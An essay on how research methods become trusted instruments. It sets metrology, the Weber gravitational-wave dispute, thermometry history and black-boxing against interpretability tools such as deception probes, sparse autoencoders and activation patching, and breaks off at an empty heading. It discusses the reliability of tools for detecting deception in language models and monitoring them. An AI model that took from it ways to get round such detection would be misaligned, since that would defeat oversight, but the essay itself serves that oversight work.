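# How research methods become trusted instruments, and whether interpretability tools have

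## What makes a research method an instrument?

Researchers usually study and argue over a new scientific method at first, asking what it detects, when it fails and whether its results mean what they seem to mean. Some methods later become instruments, meaning that people outside the group that built them rely on their readings without re-testing how they work. A nurse who reads 38.5 °C on a clinical thermometer, for example, acts on the reading without first checking how the sensor works.

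The question now is whether methods for looking inside AI systems have reached the same standing. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers tuned during training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that engineers specify how such a model learns but not what it learns. Interpretability researchers try to find out what it has learned by examining the network's internals. Judging their methods as instruments requires knowing what instruments have to do, and metrology, the science of measurement, has the most settled vocabulary for that.

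Much of the vocabulary comes from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which brings together eight international organizations. The third edition of its *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (JCGM, 2012) is based on the premise that measurement follows the same basic principles in physics, chemistry, laboratory medicine, biology and engineering. A fourth edition went out for a vote in 2026 with the old definition of measurement uncertainty because two working groups could not agree on a new one, according to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026).

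### Reading a thermometer

Suppose a nurse puts a glass thermometer under a patient's tongue. The measurand, which JCGM defines as the "quantity intended to be measured", is the patient's body temperature. The indication is the final state of the device, here the height of a mercury column against a scale. The measurement outcome is the claim someone then makes about the patient, for instance that the body temperature is 38.5 °C, give or take 0.1 °C. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) gives outcomes a general form: "quantity Q associated with object O has value q with uncertainty U".

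Inferring body temperature from the height of a mercury column requires assuming that the thermometer has stayed in place long enough to warm up, that the mercury expands evenly, and that the patient has not just drunk hot tea. If one of these assumptions changes, the same column height supports a different temperature, as Tal explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. JCGM gives the example of someone who wants a steel rod's length at 20 °C but measures it in a room at 23 °C, and so has to correct for the rod's expansion. An instrument can also disturb what it measures. For example, some voltmeters lower the voltage of the battery they are connected to.

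The measurand may be loosely defined. "Body temperature" could mean the temperature of the mouth, the armpit or the blood near the heart, and these differ. Unless the definition specifies which one, a better thermometer will not remove the spread. JCGM calls this spread definitional uncertainty and treats it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that measurand.

### Calibrating, adjusting and validating

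Calibration relates an instrument's indications to known values. JCGM defines it in two steps. First, someone applies the instrument to standards whose values and uncertainties are already known, and records the indications. Then they use that record to establish "a relation for obtaining a measurement result from an indication". For a thermometer, the standards might be melting ice and a water bath whose temperature has been measured with a more accurate thermometer. OSAC's *Calibration*, an entry in an American lexicon for forensic scientists, repeats JCGM's definition word for word.

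People often confuse calibration with adjustment. If a thermometer reads 0.4 degrees high, a technician can calibrate it by noting the offset and subtracting it from every reading, or adjust it by shifting the scale until it reads correctly. Calibration has to come before adjustment, and the instrument usually needs calibrating again afterwards. Fitting a classifier to labelled examples resembles adjustment because it pushes the outputs towards prescribed answers, so success on those same examples cannot also count as calibration.

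A well-calibrated instrument may still be unsuitable for a particular use. JCGM defines "verification" as objective evidence that an item meets specified requirements, and "validation" as verification where those requirements "are adequate for an intended use". In its example, laboratories ordinarily use a procedure to measure the concentration of nitrogen in water, and may also validate it for human serum. The second use needs its own evidence because serum contains proteins, glucose and other substances that water does not, and any of them might distort the reading.

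Psychologists face a harder version of the problem. Even if a questionnaire on English comprehension gives repeatable scores that fit a statistical model well, it may be unclear whether it measures comprehension. Validating it means showing that it measures the intended attribute, often by checking whether different procedures aimed at that attribute agree. A stricter definition by the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires that the attribute exist and that variations in it cause the variations in the scores. Interpretability tools are more like questionnaires than thermometers, because a thermometer can be checked against melting ice, while there is no ready-made reference for deception.

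Two further terms describe how a method spreads. Standardization means fixing materials, procedures and reporting so that different people obtain comparable results. Black-boxing, a term used in Bruno Latour's sociology of science but absent from JCGM's vocabulary, means that users look only at a method's inputs and outputs, and no longer at how it works. (AI researchers use "black box" differently, for models whose computations are hard to follow.) Black-boxing is not evidence of quality, since users can stop asking how a method works before anyone has validated it.

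### Tools for reading AI models

As a language model processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Six kinds of tools work on these activations.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. It then scores the activations from new texts. According to Barez and colleagues, high accuracy shows that a classifier can recover the labelled property from the activations, but not whether the model uses it. People still commonly read a high score as a sign that the model is deceiving.

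In activation patching, a researcher intervenes while the model runs on one prompt, replacing a chosen component's activations with reference values, usually from a run on an altered prompt, and records the change in the output. The effect is M(normal run) − M(patched run), where M is a score such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. If patching in activations from a prompt about Italy changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", researchers usually conclude that the component carries the information that decides the answer.

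A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a short list of active features from a large learned dictionary. People or other language models label each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. When a feature labeled "flattery" is active, researchers usually claim that the model is representing flattery.

Circuit tracing takes a single prompt and a replacement model, in which features of this kind stand in for part of the original network's computation. It produces a graph of features with weighted links, which readers treat as the steps by which the model reached its answer. The replacement only approximates the original, and someone has to prune the graph and group its features to make it readable.

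Steering changes the text a model writes by adding a chosen direction to its activations. Researchers often find the direction by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. If the text becomes more flattering, they infer that the direction encodes flattery. Most people use steering to control a model. It works as a measurement only when someone treats the change in the text as evidence about the model's internals.

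Other tools put activations into words. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt that induces the model to describe it, while LatentQA and Activation Oracles use a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. Because all of these tools produce fluent prose, it is easy to claim that the prose describes what the activation represents. Barez and colleagues warn that the describing model may instead reconstruct the original input and guess from that.

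### What the tools are supposed to measure

In each case one can name an intended measurand, and in each case the name leaves something important open.

| Tool | Intended measurand | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Whether the model represents a property, such as deception | What counts as deception; whether information the model never uses counts |
| Activation patching | How much a component contributes to a behaviour | Compared with which replacement activations |
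| Sparse autoencoder | The concepts present in an activation | Whether the model has a fixed stock of concepts apart from the learned dictionary |
| Circuit tracing | The steps that produced an answer | How fine a step is, and how much of the computation a graph may omit |
| Steering | The concept that a direction encodes | Whether the text changed because of that concept or through a side effect |
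| Description in words | The content of an activation | Whether "content" covers everything one could infer from it or only what the model uses |

Patching shows how a choice of method can become part of the definition of what is measured. Researchers may take the reference activations from an altered prompt, use the model's average activations, or set the component to zero. Two laboratories that choose differently are measuring different quantities under the same name. This is like measuring the steel rod at different temperatures, except that the laboratories have no expansion formula to convert one result into the other.

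Everyday concepts are hard to measure for a different reason. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that concepts such as poverty or race have too many aspects for a single scale to capture without loss of meaning. Deception may well be another such concept. It shades into error, role-play, tact and omission, and whoever labels a probe's training examples tacitly decides which of these cases count as deception.

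If the tool defines the measurand, so that a "feature" is whatever a sparse autoencoder finds, the autoencoder cannot be wrong about features. It therefore cannot be calibrated, and its output supports no claim about the model beyond the output itself. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed something similar for physics in 1927, when he defined length by the operations that measure it. Tal lists among the faults of this view that it made measuring operations automatically reliable. A vague measurand is acceptable in a young method, since the concept of temperature also became more precise as thermometers improved, but it limits how much a calibration can establish in the meantime.

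Strict metrologists might object that some of these tools do not measure at all, because JCGM restricts measurement to properties that have a magnitude, and whether a model is lying is a yes-or-no question. Tal also allows outcomes that are not numbers, which suits interpretability better. The draft fourth edition of JCGM's vocabulary moves closer to Tal's view by giving more room to properties without magnitude.

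### Five marks of an instrument

The measurement and validation literature suggests a working checklist of five criteria for calling a method an instrument: a defined quantity to measure, calibration on known cases that resemble the intended ones, stated error rates, agreement between independent laboratories, and reliable use by outsiders. No standards body has issued this list, and a method can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. A method also meets the criteria for a particular use, so a thermometer suitable for measuring fevers is not suitable for measuring the temperature of a kiln.

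The definition comes first because one cannot calibrate against a value or count errors without knowing what is being measured. JCGM asks that the definition specify the kind of quantity and the state of the thing that has it. For a deception probe, this would mean naming the model, the layer and the position in the text, and stating how a deceptive answer differs from a mistaken one.

Calibration needs both positive controls, which are known cases where the tool should report something, and negative controls, where it should report nothing. Metrologists call the reading from a negative control a blank indication. They take it from a sample similar to the one under study, because a blank that differs in many ways tests very little. Interpretability researchers can plant a behaviour in a model, so they know the right answer in advance. But a planted behaviour may not resemble one that arose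 in ordinary training. Evidence from the first may then not hold for the second, just as a method shown to measure nitrogen accurately in water may not do so in serum.

The error statement for a measured quantity is an uncertainty, the spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to that quantity. A yes-or-no tool needs two error rates, one for false alarms and one for misses. Chemists build both into the detection limit, the smallest amount a procedure can reliably detect, and the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry recommends a default of 0.05 for each. That default would not suit every purpose, since a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 500 of every 10,000 innocent conversations.

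Agreement between laboratories is a stricter test of a method than repeating one's own experiment. JCGM's reproducibility conditions include "different locations, operators, measuring systems". Barez and colleagues propose an evaluation framework for interpretability with a stability test that varies random seeds, settings and prompt wording but does not require a second laboratory. They also report that researchers in the field often say too little about reproducibility, even though many of their techniques are sensitive to choices that should not matter. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because laboratories that share a flawed set of labelled examples can all reach the same wrong answer. Metrologists would call such results precise but inaccurate, and the error can be found only by testing the method on cases where the answer is already known.

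The last mark is that people who did not build the tool can follow its written procedure and draw correct conclusions from the results. Barez and colleagues suggest testing the second requirement directly by checking whether people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs better with the tool's explanation than without it. They worry that current practice rewards explanations for being persuasive when they should be faithful to the model. Wide use is therefore weak evidence of reliable use. A tool that falls short on several marks can still be useful in research. The same survey recommends probes for generating hypotheses and for triage before further analysis, but lists judging a model's safety from probing results among their inappropriate uses.

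## How does calibration justify trust in a new instrument?

Anyone can calibrate a thermometer with melting ice. The builders of the first instrument of its kind often have nothing comparable, because nobody has yet detected what they are looking for. They usually make a surrogate signal, a known input that stands in for the phenomenon, and check that the instrument responds to it correctly. Sociologists and philosophers of science have argued since the 1970s about whether success with a surrogate is a good reason to trust the instrument on the real phenomenon. Much of the argument concerns Joseph Weber's search for gravitational waves.

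### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins began fieldwork among gravitational-wave physicists in 1972 and published the core of his argument in 1975, as Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, recalls. He later named it the experimenter's regress. Step by step, it runs:

1. To find out whether a phenomenon exists, scientists have to look for it with a good detector.
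2. A good detector is one that gives correct results.
3. Where scientists disagree about whether the phenomenon exists, they also disagree about which result is correct.
4. They therefore cannot tell whether a detector is good without first settling the question they built it to answer.

Repeating the experiment does not obviously help. If a second team gets a different result, the first team may have been wrong or the second may have been clumsy. Collins holds that experimental skill depends so much on tacit knowledge that people can check it only by its results. The physicist and historian Allan Franklin, his main opponent, describes the circle in *How to Avoid the Experimenters’ Regress* (1999): a correct outcome is one that a good apparatus produces, and a good apparatus is one that produces the correct outcome.

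Collins's regress argument has force only where scientists have no other sign that the apparatus works, and often they do have one. Collins also studied a physicist named Harrison, who had great trouble building two copies of a type of gas laser although he had built such lasers before and knew the experts. It was clear when he had succeeded, because a working laser of that type can vaporize concrete. Franklin, who discusses the case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, wonders why it appears in an argument for the regress. It does at least illustrate that the argument applies only when the outcome itself is in dispute.

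*Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (Boyd, 2021) retells the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's account of such a dispute between Robert Boyle and Christiaan Huygens in the 1660s. Huygens had built his own air-pump. When he pumped out the air around a barometer tube, ordinary water in the tube fell, but, oddly, water that he had first purged of air stayed up. He came to treat this as the mark of a good pump. Boyle, who had not seen the effect, took it as a sign that Huygens's pump was poor and suggested that he check it with a gauge. Both men were using the disputed result to judge the pump that produced it, so their reasoning was circular.

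### Weber's bars

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that accelerating masses give off gravitational waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Weber, at the University of Maryland, tried to detect them with aluminium cylinders, the main ones weighing about a ton and a half. He hung each cylinder from a wire in a vacuum, used layers of lead and rubber to block outside vibration, and attached crystals that turned any vibration of the metal into an electrical signal.

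Heat makes the metal bar in Weber's gravitational-wave detector vibrate, so a single peak in its signal is weak evidence of a wave. Weber therefore ran one bar in Maryland and another at Argonne, near Chicago, and counted the times both signals crossed a threshold together. He then shifted one record in time relative to the other and counted again to estimate how many coincidences chance would produce. Waves that struck both bars should produce extra coincidences when the records are not shifted.

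Weber first claimed about two dozen events in 81 days, according to Inside Science, and by 1973 he was reporting several a day. That rate was about a thousand times the maximum calculated from general relativity, according to Franklin's *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Nautilus, 2017). Other physicists still took the claim seriously enough to build their own bars. One of them, James Levine of IBM, later recalled that he was most persuaded by a pattern that followed the Earth's rotation relative to the stars, as a source at a fixed place in the sky would produce.

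Six other experiments found nothing. *No gravity‐wave confirmation by the new experiments* (Physics Today, 1973) reports that Levine and his IBM colleague Richard Garwin saw no signals in 18 days of data, and that J. Anthony Tyson of Bell Labs saw none in three months. But a null result can mean either that the phenomenon is absent or that the apparatus cannot detect it. *Doing Much About Nothing* (Franklin, 2004) studies this problem at length. The critics tried to exclude the second possibility by injecting pulses of known energy into their bars, and they detected the pulses. Neither Weber nor his critics could find such pulses using Weber's method of analysis.

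Weber and his critics processed the signal differently. A ringing bar has an amplitude *p* and a phase φ, which the electronics delivered as two numbers, *x* = *p* cos φ and *y* = *p* sin φ. These are the coordinates of a point that heat keeps moving at random around a plane. Weber looked for sudden changes in *x*² + *y*², the square of the point's distance from the centre, which tracks the energy in the bar. His method missed pulses that pushed the point around the centre, because they changed the phase but left the energy almost the same. His critics measured how far the point jumped in any direction. Weber's method is called the nonlinear algorithm and theirs the linear one.

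David Douglass of the University of Rochester also found an error in one of Weber's computer programs that had nothing to do with pulses. Garwin described it in *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, a letter published in Physics Today in December 1974. The program read the data in records of 1,000 time bins, each a tenth of a second long. If one antenna's signal crossed the threshold in the first or last bin of a record, the program wrongly matched that event with the next one from the other antenna, whenever it came, and logged a coincidence. This error alone created nearly all of the "real" coincidences on a four-day tape that Douglass examined.

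Weber had also reported an excess of coincidences between a Maryland bar and Douglass's bar in Rochester, at 2.6 standard deviations above chance. He had assumed that both laboratories used the same clock time, but one kept Eastern Daylight Time and the other Greenwich Mean Time. The coincidences were therefore between events about four hours apart, too far apart for the same gravitational wave to have caused both.

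Levine then showed how easily a choice of threshold could produce an effect. He generated two independent streams of random numbers, cut them into 40 segments, and for each segment chose whichever of nine combinations of thresholds gave the most coincidences at zero delay. The number expected by chance was 1,811. He got 258 more, an excess of about six standard deviations, although the data contained no signal. Garwin called this an extreme example, but it showed that selection could create an excess like Weber's, and he used it to demand that the Maryland group publish how it selected data.

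Weber replied in the same issue that two other laboratories had made larger errors than his in processing the tape, and that the tape still contained about eight events a day after all corrections. He added that Garwin's bar had a tenth the mass of the smallest detector then operating in Maryland. In *More on gravity waves* (Physics Today, 1975) he published a corrected histogram of the tape with an excess of 5.7 standard deviations. A year later he reported that the excess persisted across a wide range of thresholds. By then few physicists were following his work. Franklin counts seven citations of this later defence between 1977 and 1981, none very positive, and no attempt to answer it.

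### Did the test pulses resemble gravitational waves?

Collins accepts that calibration can settle ordinary cases. A technician who calibrates a voltmeter assumes that an unknown voltage will affect it as the standard voltages did, which Collins says hardly counts as an assumption. Injecting a pulse into an aluminium bar involves a larger assumption, because nobody had a gravitational wave to compare with the pulse. Whether the pulse was a fair surrogate depended on what gravitational waves were like, which was part of what the physicists were trying to find out.

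Weber admitted that the linear algorithm was better at finding short pulses. But when his group ran both algorithms on two and a half months of data, the nonlinear one found more events. He concluded that the real waves were not short pulses. He suggested that they were longer and drifted in frequency as they passed, which would move the point on the plane outward or inward, letting his method detect them. The argument about whose detector worked became an argument about the properties of the waves. Collins generalizes from this that scientists decide whether a phenomenon exists and what it is like in the same step.

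Collins thinks Weber could have gone further and rejected the calibration pulses altogether. The experimenters made the pulses electrostatically, and one researcher objected that a push on one end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave that acts on the whole bar. He tried to calibrate his own detector with the varying gravitational pull of a small rotating bar. This method was also open to challenge, because the pull of a nearby mass is ordinary gravitational attraction at close range, whereas the waves Weber sought had travelled across space. Collins argues that Weber narrowed the range of interpretations open to him by accepting the electrostatic pulses, and that this concession did more to end the dispute than the calibration itself.

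Franklin answers that scientists can argue for the adequacy of a surrogate and test it, as they do with any other assumption. He says that most physics experiments give no reason to doubt the surrogate, and that physicists work hard to resolve doubts when they arise. To resolve doubts about theirs, Weber's critics ran his nonlinear algorithm on their own data and still found nothing, and they searched explicitly for long pulses. Weber had also suggested that a weak wave might release energy stored in his bars, which would make them more sensitive than calculated. Ronald Drever and his colleagues tested this by injecting pulses too weak to cross the threshold, to see whether stored energy would amplify them. None became detectable in two months. They also sent in trains of five equal pulses, reasoning that if the bars stored energy, the first pulse would use it up and produce the largest response,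 but all five produced about the same response.

Other evidence against Weber did not depend on the pulses. His excess of coincidences fell entirely within a single tenth-of-a-second bin, but his electronics included a filter that should have smeared any sudden disturbance of the bars over several bins. Levine simulated the apparatus and found this smearing. Longer waves would presumably have made such a narrow peak harder to explain. The programming error, the clock mix-up and Levine's random numbers worked as negative controls. They showed ways Weber's procedure could report coincidences when there was no wave, and seeing this did not require knowing what a gravitational wave looks like.

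For this reason, Franklin seems right that physicists had good grounds for rejecting Weber's claim by 1975. But the pulses alone may not have supplied those grounds. Collins's interviews suggest that much else went into the decision. When he asked physicists in the early 1970s why they believed one experiment over another, their reasons included the experimenter's personality, the size and prestige of his university, and his nationality. Feiten objects in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that scientists may use such criteria even when scientific ones are available, so the interviews cannot establish that scientific criteria were lacking. Feiten also quotes Collins's interview with a member of Garwin's group, who said that an ordinary paper reporting a null result "would have just sunk without trace" and that the group wanted a result firm enough to end the matter. Weber's own critics,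 as well as Weber, had criticized five of the six negative experiments. On Collins's account, Garwin's forceful intervention persuaded people to add the negative results together.

Collins has complained that Franklin misreads him as calling the critics irrational and replication impossible. The two have since moved closer. In a joint 2016 chapter, they agree that acceptance of a result has some social component, but still disagree about historical method and what some of the physicists intended. Collins grants there that epistemological criteria are necessary to establish a new phenomenon, but denies that they are sufficient in deep disputes.

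### Choosing a thermometer without a standard

A surrogate helps calibrate an instrument only if researchers already know its value. They know it from an earlier instrument, which was calibrated against one earlier still. The philosopher Uljana Feest distinguishes this chain of calibrations from Collins's circle, and Boyd adopts the distinction. Testing a detector on a well-understood surrogate breaks the circle within a single experiment, but the result still depends on trusting the earlier instrument that measured the surrogate.

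Until 2019, the calibration chain for mass ended at a platinum-alloy cylinder near Paris, which by definition had a mass of exactly one kilogram. When metrologists compared it with other prototypes, they found that the masses had shifted relative to one another, and they came to suspect that the cylinder had changed too. An end point fixed by convention does not have to be correct in any other sense.

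In the 1840s scientists agreed on two fixed points for temperature, the freezing and boiling of water, but thermometers filled with different fluids disagreed elsewhere on the scale. Scientists could not find out which fluid expands evenly by plotting its volume against temperature, because that requires a thermometer they already trust. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang reconstructs in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how the French physicist Victor Regnault got round this problem. Regnault assumed only that a body has one temperature at a time, so thermometers of the same type should agree in the same bath, whatever its true temperature. Chang calls this requirement comparability.

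Regnault made mercury thermometers from different kinds of glass. They agreed at the fixed points, where he had calibrated them, but differed by several degrees at high temperatures because the glasses expanded differently. Thermometers he filled with air at different starting pressures agreed closely, so he preferred air.

Regnault's comparability test could rule out a type of thermometer even though nobody knew the true temperature, and it ruled out mercury thermometers. But comparability does not prove that air expands evenly with temperature. And the test eliminates a type whose readings depend on an incidental feature of its construction only if the tester thinks to vary that feature. If Regnault had made all his mercury thermometers from one batch of glass, they would probably have passed.

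In Boyd's summary, Chang sees the history of thermometry as a spiral. People first trusted their sense of hot and cold, and accepted early instruments partly because these mostly agreed with it. They then used the instruments to show where sensation goes wrong. The starting point did not need to be certain, because people could correct it later with the instruments it had helped them choose.

Agreement matters even more in Tal's philosophy of measurement. He argues that calibrating an instrument means modelling the whole measuring process and testing whether the model's consequences fit those of other such models. His example is a caliper, a tool with adjustable jaws for measuring width. The simple way to calibrate it is to close it on metal blocks of known width and record the readings. A more accurate method, which he calls white-box calibration, also models the roughness of the contact,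 the temperature of the object and the resolution of the display, then uses the model to predict the width from the reading. On this view, comparison with a standard is neither necessary nor sufficient for calibration, and an instrument is accurate to the extent that its predictions converge with those of other instruments.

Boyd agrees that metrologists need such models, but she worries about convergence because predictions can agree with one another whatever the world is like. If measurements were only predictions, she argues, calibration could no longer break the regress. The metal blocks still matter because the caliper has to touch them. Regnault's work suggests how to keep what is useful in both positions. He also relied on agreement between instruments, but he compared physical devices in a hot bath, and their readings could have disagreed and in some cases did.

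In modern particle physics, calibration is not always finished before measurement begins. At the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, physicists have to calibrate how well a detector measures the energy of jets, the sprays of particles that fly out of a collision. They do this partly with data from collisions that contain top quarks, and they use the same kinds of data to study the top quark. The philosopher Slobodan Perović, whose analysis Boyd discusses, concludes that calibration there is less independent of the outcome than Franklin's account suggests. He does not think this revives the regress, because physicists hold some quantities at values that other experiments have established, such as the mass of the W boson, one of the particles into which a top quark decays. Boyd replies that traditional calibration plays a larger part in this example than Perović allows. On either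 view, the procedure is circular only to the extent that no outside measurement constrains it.

### Reasons besides calibration

Regnault compared thermometers of one type, but the philosopher Ian Hacking put more weight on agreement between instruments that work on different physical principles. Biologists saw the same pattern of small dots, called dense bodies, in cells under ordinary, fluorescence and electron microscopes, among others. If the dots were an artefact, several unrelated physical processes would have had to produce the same false pattern, which Hacking thought a preposterous coincidence. A critic can answer that we need a theory of microscopes to know which ones work differently. Franklin accepts this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) but holds that the argument survives, because different apparatuses have different backgrounds and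 errors.

Hacking's other reason was intervention. Someone using a microscope can inject fluid into a cell or stain it, then check that the cell swells or changes colour as expected. Seeing the predicted change supports both the observation and the microscope. Neither reason depends much on a correct theory of the instrument. When Ernst Abbe showed that diffraction was essential to how microscopes form images, biologists revised their theory of the microscope and kept trusting what they saw.

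A radio astronomer cannot inject anything into a distant galaxy, and some phenomena are visible to only one kind of apparatus. For such cases, Franklin lists other strategies, including calibration. His example is a new spectrometer that reproduces the Balmer series, the well-known set of lines in the light of hydrogen. A related check is to look for an artefact that should be present. Chemists who had to dissolve a sample in oil to take its infrared spectrum expected to see the oil's spectrum too, and gained confidence when they did.

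Other strategies concern the result itself. Scientists who believed they had recorded electric discharges in Saturn's rings argued for this by ruling out faulty telemetry, lightning, dust and the planet's surroundings as causes. Galileo's early telescope might have produced false spots of light near Jupiter, but it was very unlikely to produce spots that eclipsed one another and obeyed Kepler's law of planetary motion. A well-supported theory of the phenomenon or the apparatus can also help justify trust in a result.

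Franklin's statistical strategy is directly relevant to Weber. In the 1960s particle physicists announced a new particle when they saw a bump three standard deviations above the background, which chance produces in a given bin 0.27% of the time. They raised the requirement to four standard deviations, or 0.0064%, after someone pointed out that they plotted so many graphs each year that a three-standard-deviation bump was quite likely to appear somewhere by chance. Levine's selected thresholds took advantage of the same problem.

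Franklin says that physicists choose among these strategies, and that no single strategy or fixed combination guarantees a correct result. Boyd thinks the list needs more order. For her, the instruments must work, and the experimenters must have calibrated them, understand them well enough for the purpose, have dealt with plausible sources of error, and use suitable statistics where relevant. Confirmation by independent methods is desirable but not always possible. Intervention is optional, since disturbing an object may interfere with studying its natural state. This ordering would probably disappoint Hacking, but it fits the Weber case, where the critics could confirm each other's null results but still had to show that each bar could detect a pulse.

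The most recent version of Franklin's list adds blind analysis, in which researchers fix their criteria for good data without knowing how these will affect the result. Weber's critics suspected that he had done the opposite. Collins quotes one physicist who described Weber turning knobs until a signal appeared, though the physicist had not seen this himself. Collins suggests that Weber may have carried over habits from wartime service on a submarine chaser, where it was better to waste a few depth charges on a false alarm than to miss a submarine that could sink the ship.

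### A secret signal at LIGO

Physicists after Weber built a far more sensitive instrument, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO). It uses lasers to measure changes of about a ten-thousandth of a proton's diameter in the length of its four-kilometre arms. Between Weber's work and 2015, other groups made about half a dozen claims to have seen gravitational waves. Collins records that all of them were fiercely disputed and rejected, so LIGO's scientists had reason to test themselves as well as their detectors.

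Gravitational-wave researchers tested their methods with blind injections, false signals that a group of four people secretly put into the detectors. Everyone in the collaboration knew who the four were, but not whether or when they would add a signal. *Certainty is a contact sport* quotes the journalist Nicola Twilley's account of a case in 2010. The detectors recorded what looked like a strong signal, and after six months of analysis the scientists concluded that it was a gravitational wave from somewhere in the constellation Canis Major. Just before they submitted their results for publication, they learned that the signal was fake.

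The critics who injected pulses into aluminium bars knew what they had put in and when, and were testing whether a bar and an algorithm could respond. The 2010 injection tested a longer chain, from the detectors through the software and the statistical arguments to the collaboration's decision that it had enough evidence to publish. Because the injection was secret, nobody analysing the data could adjust a threshold to fit a known signal or relax on the assumption that it was only a test.

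Collins, who watched the analysis of this signal, nicknamed the "Big Dog", and of an earlier injection, the "Equinox Event", draws a different conclusion. He argues that the injected data should have been decisive, but the scientists could interpret them only by using assumptions and procedures that no calculation could prove, and they had to agree on these among themselves. He is probably right about the process, but there was an outside check on the agreement, because four people knew the answer and could have revealed that the collaboration had got it wrong.

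The 2010 exercise was a single positive control, so it did not show how often the collaboration would announce a signal that was not there. A milder form of Weber's old objection also still applied, because the injected signal had to be based on an expectation of what a gravitational wave looks like, and the collaboration might still have missed an unexpected kind of wave.

On 14 September 2015 LIGO recorded a signal that the collaboration announced as real the following February. Collins first assumed it was another false alarm but changed his mind within days. As a sociologist, he explains the change by examining why no mainstream scientist doubted the signal, not by saying that the waves were real this time. He expects physicists to judge the competence of gravitational-wave experiments by their outcomes from now on, because they now agree on what a correct outcome is. This agreement ends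 the experimenter's regress, so physicists can check a detector by its results, as the man with the laser could check it by whether it vaporized concrete.

Calibration gives a reason to trust an instrument, though further evidence can overturn that reason. It is as strong as the case that the surrogate resembles the target. Every surrogate differs from its target somehow, so a critic has to name a difference that would change the instrument's response, as Weber did when he proposed longer waves. Defenders of the calibration then have to test that difference, as Weber's opponents did when they searched for long pulses. The resemblance is hardly in dispute when the surrogate is a standard voltage, but there was a good deal to argue about when it was an electrostatic push on one end of an aluminium bar. Researchers who test an interpretability tool on a mechanism they planted in a model themselves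 also have to argue that the mechanism resembles their real target.

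## What do standardization and black-boxing add?

Calibration can persuade the people who carried it out and anyone who studies their records. Most later users receive the method as a manual, a kit or a machine and start work without calibrating it or studying those records. Historians and sociologists of science have several explanations of how a method gets to this point, which bear on whether the new users have the same grounds for trust as the inventors had.

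### From the laboratory to the catalogue

Latour (1987), in *Science in Action*, borrowed the term "black box" from cybernetics, where people draw a box in place of a machine too complicated to describe. The opening chapter, *Opening Pandora's Black Box*, follows John Whittaker, a programmer who uses a computer to make pictures of DNA. The computer needs small repairs every week, and Francis Crick has just lectured at the institute on problems with biology's "basic dogma", but Whittaker does not have to redesign the computer or work out the shape of DNA again. Both were once uncertain, and both are now parts of his program. Latour argues that each new use makes a result harder to dispute, since a sceptic would have to challenge everything that people have built on it.

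Hans-Jörg Rheinberger, a molecular biologist turned historian of science, describes the same change from inside the laboratory. He distinguishes epistemic things, which scientists are trying to learn about, from technical objects, such as instruments, which are stable enough to work with. According to The HPS Podcast's summary of his view, some epistemic things stabilize into technical objects, which scientists then use to explore new epistemic things. In one of his cases, Paul Zamecnik and his colleagues wanted to learn how cells build proteins, so they studied extracts of broken cells that could still make them. By 1961, other biologists were adding synthetic RNA to an extract of this type and using the resulting protein to decipher the genetic code.

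In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura asked why laboratories with different aims and tight budgets would all adopt the same method. She studied recombinant DNA techniques, which cut DNA, join pieces from different species and copy the result. Biologists once separated pieces of DNA by length in a centrifuge, and few had the "golden hands" for it. Then companies began selling equipment for electrophoresis, in which an electric field pulls DNA through a gel and shorter pieces travel further. Experiments that needed this separation multiplied. Suppliers sold enzymes by mail order, and in 1982 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory published a manual of recipes. Walter Gilbert, who helped invent a way to read the sequence of DNA, gave a gene to a student who had never sequenced DNA, and the student read about 1,000 bases correctly in seven months.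 By 1986 machines did this work, and their operators needed to know only which chemicals to load.

Fujimura calls what spread a package because it combined a theory with techniques. The theory held that normal genes can turn into oncogenes, genes that cause cancer. The techniques let biologists test the theory, and the theory gave cancer researchers a reason to adopt the techniques. One group received so many requests for its oncogene probes (pieces of DNA that stick to a matching gene, unrelated to the probes used on language models) that a technician spent all day preparing and posting them. Fujimura calls these probes black boxes because their makers had designed them around hypotheses about cancer, so a laboratory that ordered a probe also got the hypotheses built into it.

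In a 1993 essay on metrology, Joseph O'Connell examined what happens after a method has spread. Two laboratories get the same value for a voltage because people have carried physical standards between them, or between each of them and a common reference, and compared instruments at every stop. Metrologists had to do the same with copies of the kilogram. On his account, a unit is universal only as far as its standards have been carried. The historian Simon Schaffer similarly writes in *Ceremonies of Measurement* that it is "neither easy nor self-evident" to get measures to move or work together.

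These writers disagree about what makes a method stable. Latour puts most weight on how many people and projects depend on it. Rheinberger thinks a thing becomes a tool when it behaves predictably enough in experiments for scientists to ask about something else. Fujimura emphasizes costs and careers, since a package lets a researcher choose a problem that the laboratory can finish and publish. O'Connell thinks stability takes constant upkeep, because instruments drift and someone has to keep comparing them with a standard. His account bears most directly on whether a reading is right. A standard sent to a laboratory can expose a faulty instrument, whereas a recipe book or an attractive theory can spread for years without any such comparison.

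### The plasmid prep

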